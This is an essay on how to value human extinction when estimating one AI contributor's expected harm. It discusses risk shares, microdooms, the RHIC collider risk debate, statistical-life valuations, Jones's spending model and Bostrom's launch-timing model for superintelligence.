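# How to value extinction when estimating one person's expected harm

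## How one contributor's expected harm is calculated

Expected harm is the size of a possible loss multiplied by the probability that the loss happens. Insurers and safety engineers use it to compare likely small accidents with unlikely large ones. Philosophers and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the same sum to human extinction, because some of the people who build AI systems think that a future system, far more capable than today's, could escape human control and kill everyone. Someone who helps to build such systems may want to know how much of that danger is theirs. The usual calculation has two factors:

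expected harm = Δp × S

Δp, the risk share, is the probability of human extinction if one contributor does their work minus the probability if they don't. A safety researcher whose work succeeds has a negative Δp, and the formula then gives the harm they avert. S, the stakes multiplier, is the size of the loss if extinction happens. It can be any of three figures. The present-deaths figure counts the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive, the generations figure counts the lives people would otherwise have lived on Earth, and the cosmic figure counts the lives that would be possible if civilisation spread into space or into digital minds, which run on computers.

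### A risk share of one in a million

Nobody can measure Δp directly. A common way to get a rough value is to divide the total chance of extinction by the number of contributors. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and 100,000 contributors share that chance equally, each one's share is 0.1 / 100,000 = 10^-6, or one in a million.

People inside the AI laboratories give the 10% figure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance at above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate, and he later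 said that the risk from today's models is low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high" in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Other insiders don't name a number. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who didn't know his probability of literal extinction but saw a number of ways AI could go badly for humanity.

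All of these numbers are opinions. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign", since AI has never caused an extinction and there is no record from which to calculate a rate. She also reports that in a 2022 forecasting exercise, the highest median of any group for extinction by 2100 was 4.75%. Using 4.75% instead of 10% would cut Δp by about half, a trivial correction compared with those from S.

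The 100,000 figure is even rougher. It matches a guess in an older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, that "plausibly 100,000" researchers were making AI systems more capable. The essay's only supporting figure is the 30,000 people who attended a single machine-learning conference. The count leaves out chip designers, investors and managers, and including them would reduce each person's share.

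A deeper problem with the division is that an equal split gives an average, while Δp is supposed to be a marginal effect, meaning the change in risk if this one person stayed away. The marginal effect can be smaller or larger than the average. If a laboratory would fill the empty post within a month with someone just as good, the person's marginal effect is close to zero. If ten people each hold a piece of knowledge without which nobody could build the dangerous system, removing any one of them removes the whole 10% risk. Each then has a marginal effect of ten percentage points, and the ten effects add up to ten times the total risk. The division also assumes that all of the risk comes from the 100,000 people and that none of them lowers it. So 10^-6 is a convenient example, not an estimate of anybody's actual effect. The calculations below hold it fixed to isolate the effect of S.

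### The same risk share at four stakes

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (August 2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculated the expected harm of a company's decision instead of a person's career. He asked whether OpenAI could acceptably release GPT-5, then unreleased, if the release had a 10^-6 probability of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the release would kill 8,000 people on average, which he considered a lot of deaths for one technical product. He then replaced the 8 billion with 10^16, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of how many people could yet live on this planet, which raised the expected loss to 10 billion lives.

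The arithmetic is the same for one person with the same Δp. The table adds two larger values of S, both of which depend on assumptions about settling space or running minds on computers.

| What S counts | S | Expected harm at Δp = 10^-6 | Multiple of the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 × 10^9 | 8,000 deaths | 1 |
| Future lives on Earth | 10^16 | 10 billion lives | 1.25 million |
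| Lives in space or in digital minds, a smaller estimate | 10^30 | 10^24 lives | 1.25 × 10^20 |
| Lives in space or in digital minds, a larger estimate | 10^52 | 10^46 lives | 1.25 × 10^42 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 42 orders of magnitude, although the contributor has done exactly the same thing in each. Disagreements about Δp can be much smaller. Someone who thinks the total risk is 1% instead of 10%, and that a million people share it instead of 100,000, lowers every row by only a factor of a hundred. That would matter a great deal to anyone who accepts the top row, where 8,000 deaths would become 80, but the bottom row would still be 10^44 instead of 10^46.

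Häggström points out that with some of Bostrom's larger estimates, even a probability of 10^-30 produces an expected death toll in the trillions or more. But he thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a chain of events ending in global catastrophe, and cites the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 as a precedent. A person who took these calculations literally could therefore hardly leave the house. He is wary even of the figure of 8,000, since decision theorists still dispute whether one may multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He gives the result serious weight but does not treat it as a prohibition. He has some sympathy with counting future lives, but has come to think it "an impractical detour" when the danger is to people now alive.

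He calls the 10 billion an expected death toll, but nearly all of those people would never have been born, so they could not die. That is why the table has "deaths" in the top row and "lives" in the others. Whether a life that never starts is the same kind of loss as a death, or a loss at all, is a question in population ethics, and the multiplication relies on an assumed answer.

### Microdooms

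People who make these estimates sometimes use a unit called the microdoom, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe means extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The contributor in the example adds 10^-6 to the probability of extinction, which is one microdoom if the work doesn't change the probability of other existential catastrophes.

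A 2023 forum post used the same unit to estimate how much risk one person working on AI safety removes, rather than adds. The post is now dated, and its author described its models as extremely naive and simple. The models assumed that the existential risk from AI was above 20%.

For the version with the most detailed figures, the author started with 350 safety workers and assumed that together they were already lowering the risk by ten percentage points. Split equally, that is 286 microdooms each. The author instead assumed a very skewed spread, in which 10% of the workers account for 90% of the effect. The median worker then averts 31 microdooms, a worker at the 10th percentile 14, and one at the 90th percentile 269, so the mean of 286 is more than nine out of ten workers avert.

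Another version was about the effect of one extra recruit. Here the author supposed that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 points, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the headcount, so that each newcomer adds a little less than the one before. The next recruit after the first 350 averts 49 microdooms. An equal split of the same 20 points among all 100,000 would have given 2. And if one follows the curve to its end, the last recruit averts less than a fifth of a microdoom. That is the difference between an average and a marginal effect, within a single toy model. (A third version, a straight line from 350 workers to 10,000 with a ten-point gain, gave 10 microdooms per recruit.)

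All of these models assume the total and then divide it up. Nobody had shown that 350 people were lowering the risk by ten points, or by any amount, and the models don't allow for a safety worker who makes matters worse. One reader of the post cited an old argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that when most of the inputs to a formula are guesses, the output needs a much larger downward adjustment than people usually make. The running example has the same weakness as the models because it also assumes the total.

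The post valued one microdoom at 8,000 present lives, so the median worker's 31 microdooms equal 248,000 people saved. At roughly $5,000 to save a life through GiveWell's top charities, one microdoom is worth $40 million. A reader instead set S to 10^36, an estimate of how many people could eventually live in the Milky Way. One microdoom then equals 10^30 lives, and the same median worker saves about 3 × 10^31 over a career. The reader calculated that each second of research could save about 10^22 future lives.

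The reader didn't believe this, for sensible reasons. Most research turns out to have little value, some of it would have appeared a bit later anyway, and its influence usually fades soon after publication. These are all reasons to lower Δp. If they justified dividing the worker's effect by a million, which is a very large discount, the present-deaths result would fall from 248,000 lives to a quarter of one life. The other result would fall to 3 × 10^25 lives, which is as hard to believe as the original figure.

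Another reader defended the microdoom because it leaves out S. Two people who expect 10^20 and 10^40 future people will never agree on how many lives a project saves, but they may well agree on how many microdooms it averts. This defense only partly works, because a microdoom is a change in the total risk over all time, as someone pointed out in reply. Two people could agree on how much a project lowers the risk over a given period and still differ a hundredfold in microdooms, because one of them expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times as long.

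### Expected deaths and predicted deaths

An expected harm of 8,000 deaths is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast. The contributor's work doesn't kill 8,000 people in any of those outcomes. In 999,999 of a million possible histories in which the person does the work, it makes no difference to whether humanity survives. In the remaining one, it causes extinction, and 8 billion people die. That averages to 8,000 deaths per history.

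A factory whose fumes are certain to kill 8,000 people has the same expected death toll as the contributor, but a coroner could in principle identify the factory's victims. No one could trace any deaths to the contributor, even if humanity died out. At a total risk of 10%, humanity dies out in 100,000 of the million histories, and the contributor's absence would have prevented extinction in only one of them.

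With ordinary dangers, the actual number of deaths tends to be close to the expected number when many people run separate risks. If ten million drivers each run a separate one-in-a-million risk of killing a pedestrian, about ten pedestrians will die. Extinction doesn't average out this way because the 100,000 contributors all add to the probability of one event, which happens to everyone or to no one.

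### Extinction and other existential catastrophes

The value of S also depends on which catastrophe the probability refers to. *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises a conversation with an anonymous professor who works on the alignment team of a major laboratory. The professor gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. Divided equally among 100,000 people, the first figure would give each person a Δp of 2.5 × 10^-6. The second would give each person 8.5 microdooms if permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, but people would still be alive in many of the futures that make up that risk.

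In those futures, people might live on for a very long time under the control of machines, so neither the present-deaths figure of 8 billion nor the generations figure is the right S. Most of what the cosmic figure counts could still be lost. The forum post's conversion of one microdoom to 8,000 present lives therefore holds only if the catastrophe kills everybody.

Public statements about AI risk often don't separate extinction from other bad outcomes. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as Axios reported. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, collects many people's probabilities of AI "doom" and warns that their definitions, time horizons and conditions vary. Hubinger and Nanda were both talking about extinction, so their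 10% can be used in a calculation with S at 8 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a higher figure of 25%, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes it as the chance that things go "really, really badly". Multiplying that figure by 8 billion could count people as dead in futures where they had survived.

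## Counting the deaths of people now alive

The present-deaths figure is the easiest value of S to calculate because it is the world population. Around 2000, physicists debating whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth argued about multiplying a tiny risk by that number.

### A collider and 120 expected deaths

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started up, some people feared that it could produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. Two teams also looked for evidence that relied less on theory, using the similar collisions that cosmic rays have caused in nature for billions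 of years.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three physicists at the European laboratory CERN, used the observed rate of stellar explosions to put an upper bound on the risk. If cosmic rays colliding in space made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. The physicists concluded that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10^-19 per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance of catastrophe was below 2 × 10^-8, or one in 50 million. They called this bound "safe and stringent".

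The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), he multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths.

The other team's paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, based its bounds on the survival of the Moon, which has been exposed to cosmic rays for billions of years with no atmosphere to shield it. The bounds varied enormously with the team's assumptions about how strangelets form. The most conservative bound Kent considered was 10^-5, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Under a fourth set of assumptions, the Moon's survival gave no useful limit.

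All of these numbers are upper limits. Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero, and was exactly zero if current theory was right. But he argued that if somebody offers a bound as sufficient reassurance by itself, one has to ask whether one would go ahead knowing the risk was that large. The 8,000 deaths in the AI example come instead from a guess at the actual risk.

The CERN team also wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. At their bound, the chance of catastrophe is 2 × 10^-9 per year, so the expected number of catastrophes would reach one after 500 million years. The chance of losing the Earth within that time would be about 63%. Kent pointed out the mistake to them in January 2000.

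### Why expected deaths might set a floor

A chance of 2 × 10^-8 is about a typical American's risk of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which most people ignore. To show that the collider bound was still too weak, Kent used two assumptions from standard risk analysis to relate a small chance of killing everyone to a certainty of killing a smaller number.

The first is risk aversion: a gamble is at least as bad as the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The second is that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one death. Together they give:

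cost of the gamble ≥ p × cost of N deaths ≥ p × N × cost of one death

With p at 2 × 10^-8 and N at 6 billion, the gamble is at least 120 times as bad as one death. Concluding that it is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths also requires the harm per death to be no higher for 120 deaths than for 6 billion. Kent assumes this too, since in his model the harm per death never falls as the number of deaths rises.

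Kent supports the assumptions with examples from insurance and investment. People pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, and investors want higher returns for bigger risks. This is good evidence about money, but deaths may work differently. Part of what makes a death bad is the grief and hardship of the people left behind, and extinction leaves nobody behind. Someone who gives that a lot of weight could count each death as slightly less bad when everyone dies. But extinction also destroys things that a smaller disaster would spare, such as all of human culture. If those losses count, the total is probably still above Kent's floor, though for reasons other than the number of deaths.

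His test is to replace the gamble with the certain deaths and ask whether anyone would still approve the project. He guessed that most people would allow RHIC to kill fewer than about ten people, if any, and thought it clear that no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120. By the same test, a contributor with a Δp of 10^-6 would have to defend a job certain to kill 8,000.

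Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel and was one of the three physicists behind the 2 × 10^-8 bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world population. Kent quotes no argument for this and treats the remark as a reason not to trust physicists on risk. The multiplication is ordinary in other settings. If a pollutant gave each of 6 billion people a separate 2 × 10^-8 chance of dying, about 120 of them would die, and a regulator would count those deaths. A collider with the same chance of killing everyone would cause the same number of deaths on average, even though they would happen all at once or not at all. De Rújula's reaction makes more sense as an objection to the probability used, because 2 × 10^-8 was a deliberately pessimistic upper bound on the chance of something he thought would never happen.

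The Brookhaven team (Jaffe and colleagues) changed its position after Kent criticised its first draft. The draft had said that two of the weaker limits from the Moon left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent put the weakest of them at about one in 10,000, which would allow 600,000 expected deaths. The team then tightened the numbers tenfold, removed the phrase and wrote that it was not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. It also conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit. Kent (2000) commented in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the team had changed its position considerably.

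They had withdrawn the reassurance based on the limits, but they still claimed that RHIC was safe, now on the basis of the physics. Kent thought this might be defensible. But he was unhappy that the laboratory had reassured the public with the first draft, and that, as he understood it, the US government had partly relied on that draft in letting the experiments go ahead. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still pointed readers to the first draft.

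### Comparing extinction risk with other risk limits

Kent based his limit on extinction risk on a standard from the UK's National Radiological Protection Board, which set safety rules for nuclear waste sites. The board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed group of people until it was below 10^-6 per year. Kent assumed that the accidents in question would typically kill about five people, which gives 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths per year. Dividing that by the world's 6 billion people gives a limit of roughly 10^-15 per year for an event that kills everyone.

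A contributor who adds 10^-6 to the probability of extinction over a ten-year career adds 10^-7 per year, or 100 million times that limit.

The result depends heavily on adding up deaths across the whole population. The CERN team's bound means an extra risk of 2 × 10^-9 per year for each individual, which is 500 times lower than the 10^-6 the board aimed for among the people living closest to the waste. Someone who thinks safety rules exist to keep each person's risk low could therefore accept the collider on the bound alone. Kent's limit is for people who also care how many others face the same risk.

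Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at 10^-8 to 10^-9 per year, but he wasn't persuaded by the test. Everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that the deaths were hardly noticeable among the natural ones. The contributor's 10^-7 per year would also fail the asteroid test.

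An older, more relaxed precedent comes from Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. The world then had a little over 2 billion people, so he was apparently willing, in wartime, to accept about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe later suggested that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large, since calculations had shown that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere.

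Up to this point Kent had given no weight to future generations. He then added them with what he called a crude calculation. If 10^10 people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years, and humanity lasts for the billion years that the Earth has left, then:

10^10 people × 10^9 years / 10^2 years per life = 10^17 lives

That is 10^7 times the present population, so the acceptable risk falls by the same factor, from 10^-15 to 10^-22 per year. The calculation excludes space settlement, which would add more lives, and it optimistically assumes that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the planet.

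Kent saw no good reason to value an unknown person alive now over an unknown person born later. He also cited the radiation board, which said that people living at any future time should get at least as much protection as people alive now. But the board was thinking of people who will exist and could be harmed by leaking waste, not of people whom extinction would prevent from existing. Kent admitted that it was hard to say who suffers this loss.

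He suggested that readers test their views by asking whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone, if the planet stayed habitable. The number of deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes places a high value on future lives. Anyone who answers no can ignore the 10^-22 but still has to deal with the 10^-15.

He expected the objection that such limits would halt ordinary life. He answered that nobody had yet shown this with specific examples, and that more research before the experiment could almost certainly have lowered RHIC's bounds substantially.

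### Counting life-years

Everyone now alive will die eventually, so one can also count the years of life they would lose by dying early. If each person has 40 years left on average, 8,000 expected deaths amount to 320,000 expected life-years lost.

The 40 years is a round number that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses for a 40-year-old American. The world average would be somewhat different. An average of 30 years would give 240,000 life-years and an average of 50 would give 400,000, a small range compared with the uncertainty in Δp.

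Counting life-years instead of lives makes no difference when comparing two extinction risks, because extinction kills people of every age and the ratio stays at 40 to 1. It does matter when comparing extinction with something that mainly kills the old or the young. If a disease killed 8,000 people who each had five years left to live, the number of deaths would equal the contributor's expected harm, but only 40,000 life-years would be lost.

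In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's, but in February 2026 it returned to one value for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt Law School, who had told the commission that its plan to double the value for children had "no sound rationale".

### The value of a statistical life

Governments put money values on deaths to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases on what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Suppose that 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to lower their risk by one in a thousand. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.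 This value applies to small changes in risk rather than to certain death, and a microdoom changes each person's risk by a very small amount.

The United States has roughly 330 million people, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to 330 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is $3.3 billion, or $10 per American. The U.S. Department of Transportation now uses a higher value, $14.2 million for 2025, which raises the total to about $4.7 billion. Both totals exclude people outside the country and future generations.

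The method is harder to extend to the whole world, because people with less money are willing to pay less for safety. It would therefore give lower values in poorer countries, even though a death there is no less bad. At the American figure of $10 million per death, 8,000 deaths would be valued at $80 billion. The forum post's $40 million for a microdoom is 1/2,000 of that, because it is based on what a donor has to pay to save someone cheaply rather than what Americans would pay to be safer. The $40 million figure is more useful for a donor choosing between causes.

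Putting a money value on lives is disputed even for ordinary hazards. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. It had valued a life at about $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency said the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than was warranted. Critics replied that it was now valuing lives at zero, which the agency denied. If the agency's concern about false precision is fair for smog, which has decades of health data behind it, it applies much more strongly to AI.

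### How much a society should pay

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this method to a whole economy. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output (GDP) when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

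That would be the right amount to pay if the money removed the whole risk. To allow for money that removes only some of it, he models a typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of the ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. In the baseline case:

- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything
- no amount of spending can remove half of that risk
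- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest
- the person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption today

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, optimal spending is 8.3%. It falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if money is one-fifth as effective at reducing the risk.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

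| Range for the initial risk | Weight on future generations | Average share of GDP | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2% | None | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| 0 to 10% | None | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| 0 to 2% | One generation the size of today's population | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |

Only the last row depends on concern for people who aren't born yet. Jones calls the first two selfish because people in them pay only to protect their own lives. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

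His inputs don't seem to support shares this high, though. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. By the end of the ten years, the rest of a person's life is worth about 120 years of consumption (it is shorter by then, and he discounts the future slightly), so the reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120, or 0.4 years, about a quarter of what it costs.

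The problem appears to be mismatched units. Each period in the model lasts ten years, but Jones enters the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption. With both in the same units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. Giving weight to one future generation triples the benefit to about $1.27, just enough to justify some spending. The averages in the table come from the same equation and would fall too.

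The selfish argument, which counts only present lives, can still justify very large spending if the laboratory insiders are about right that the risk is 10%. At that risk, the corrected equation gives 15.8% of GDP per year, the same answer that Jones got for 1%. If the risk is 1%, whether the argument justifies very large spending depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

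### What the present-deaths figure leaves out

The largest omission is everyone who would have been born later. Kent also lists the other species that would die if the Earth were destroyed, and the loss of the record of life's evolution and nearly all records of human culture. He found no way to convert these into a number of human lives. An AI that killed only humans might spare some of these species and records.

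A smaller problem is that the people now alive are not exactly the people who would die. If extinction came in 20 years, the victims would include children born in the meantime, and many of today's older people would already have died of other causes. The total would still be around 8 billion, so the estimate would hardly change.

The figure also measures gross harm, before subtracting anything the same people might gain from AI. It is a reasonable minimum for gross harm even for someone who thinks that never being born is no loss, because that view gives no reason to discount the killing of people who already exist. Kent's limit of 10^-15 also gives future generations no weight. People who count future lives add them to the 8 billion. But the minimum applies only to S, and Δp is still a guess.

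## Counting what living people could gain as well as lose

An estimate that counts only people now alive has to include how AI might benefit them as well as how it might harm them. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, old age and other causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might prevent most of those deaths if it didn't kill everyone.

Bostrom (2026) weighs the two possibilities against each other in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Although the estimate of 10^16 future lives is his, here he takes a person-affecting stance, which considers only the interests of existing people. Philosophers dispute whether that is a good way to judge extinction. Some critics have likened AI development to Russian roulette, in which someone who was in no danger risks death. Bostrom thinks risky heart surgery is a better comparison, because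 the patient may die during the operation but will die somewhat later without it.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is the global life expectancy of 73 years minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% per year. At that rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400 years.

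If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises average remaining life when:

(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. If x is 10%, as some laboratory insiders estimate, average remaining life would be 1,260 years instead of 40.

The limit depends on how much life people gain. If superintelligence added 20 years, raising the average from 40 to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, this limit would rise to 66.7% and the earlier one to 98.6%. With no change in quality, people facing a 10% risk would need to gain only 4.4 years to break even.

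The inequality also assumes that everybody lives longer in every future without extinction. The limit can remain high without this assumption. If only one in ten of those futures brought the 1,400 years and the others left lifespans unchanged, the average across them all would be 176 years, and the limit would still be 77%.

A bigger weakness is that the sum treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as a life of 40. Bostrom himself points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying now. If only the expected number of life-years mattered, taking that bet would be exactly as good as declining it.

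### How long to wait

Developers could also delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk. During the delay people go on dying of ordinary causes, so the best launch date balances those deaths against the improvement in safety. Bostrom models this with a constant death rate before the launch, a much lower one after it, and a risk of extinction that falls by a fixed percentage each year. His solution, rearranged, says to launch once the risk has fallen to:

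(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m1 is the yearly death rate after it (1/1400), and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives a risk of 19%. At that risk, another year of research would save about 2% of the population on average, but about as many people would die of ordinary causes during the year. In this model, the best delay is eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and it is best to launch at once if the risk starts at 10%.

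Faster research lowers the launch threshold. If the risk fell by half every year, the threshold would be about 3%, and with a starting risk of 10% the best delay would be about 19 months. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the threshold would be 69%, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

Bostrom then adds three refinements in turn. A discount rate of 3% makes each later year of life count for less. A quality adjustment counts life after the launch as twice as good. Diminishing value makes an extra decade worth less to someone who already has centuries. The delays below are all for the case where research lowers the risk by 10% a year.

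| Model | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life also twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing value as well | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

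Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting shortens it, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

All of these delays are probably too short, because the model exaggerates how many people die during the wait. A death rate of 1/40 means 200 million of today's 8 billion people die in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.8%. The average person has 40 years left because the death rate is low now and will climb as today's population ages. With 0.8% in the formula, the launch threshold falls from 19% to 6%, so launching at once is no longer best if the risk starts at 10%. The best delay from a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to 11 years. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, the right answer lies between the results for the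 two death rates.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the original formula, with 10% yearly progress, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch once the risk is down to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is 13%. Bostrom therefore expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain from an earlier launch, and giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best date earlier. He rejects the view that years beyond about 70 add little to a life, which would shrink the gain from superintelligence and favour the young, who don't want to risk their first 70. One of his reasons is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

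In his more elaborate models, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, then slows again. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

Other medical progress would change the dates too. He calculates that if ordinary research cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would harm living people no more than a wait of under ten years does now. Some readers fairly complained that he gives no probability for such progress, which matters because the case for hurrying is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence.

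### Objections to the model

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an internet forum, where one reader noticed a footnote that lets x stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. By the first inequality, it would then also be worth killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. The reader thought nearly everyone would find this deal abhorrent. But anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because it risks leaving no survivors to have descendants.

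Bostrom replied that the inequality only describes when life expectancy rises and doesn't settle which risks are acceptable. He added that people may have reasons to treat a random massacre differently from letting technology develop, and that a massacre leaves people with extremely unequal lives even if everyone faced the same odds. These are good reasons to reject the massacre, but none of them comes from adding up life-years, so that sum alone can't show that a 97% or a 19% risk is worth taking.

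The same reader recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Average remaining life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. No case in the simplest timing model still called for an immediate launch, although waiting achieves nothing in the cases where research makes no progress. The 10% is arbitrary, but Bostrom's short delays clearly depend on giving future people no weight.

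In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects both to counting only people alive today and to how Bostrom measures their interests. Bostrom's paper mostly adds up well-being and ignores what people want. Häggström guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

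His point about consent doesn't depend on it. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission more obvious, because surgeons ask their patients first. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on the forum by saying that one can work out what a choice would mean for people without settling who should make it. That is true of the calculation, but a company could not treat the result as permission from 8 billion people to launch superintelligence.

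Häggström called it impractical in 2025 to take future lives into account. But doing so is harder to avoid once living people could gain as well as lose, because counting only the living can then favour a risky launch. He now complains that his own concern for future generations falls outside Bostrom's analysis.

Other readers made the related point that living people care about their children and about whether humanity survives. Bostrom thinks family concerns roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This argument applies only to relatives who are already alive, and no similar concern offsets a wish for humanity to continue.

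One participant suggested imagining that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. Living people would lose no life-years, yet the participant was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. Another doubted that people care very strongly about humanity continuing, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the most straightforward way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. But even a weak wish for humanity to continue belongs in the calculation, because living people hold it and extinction would frustrate it, though nobody knows how many life-years it is worth.

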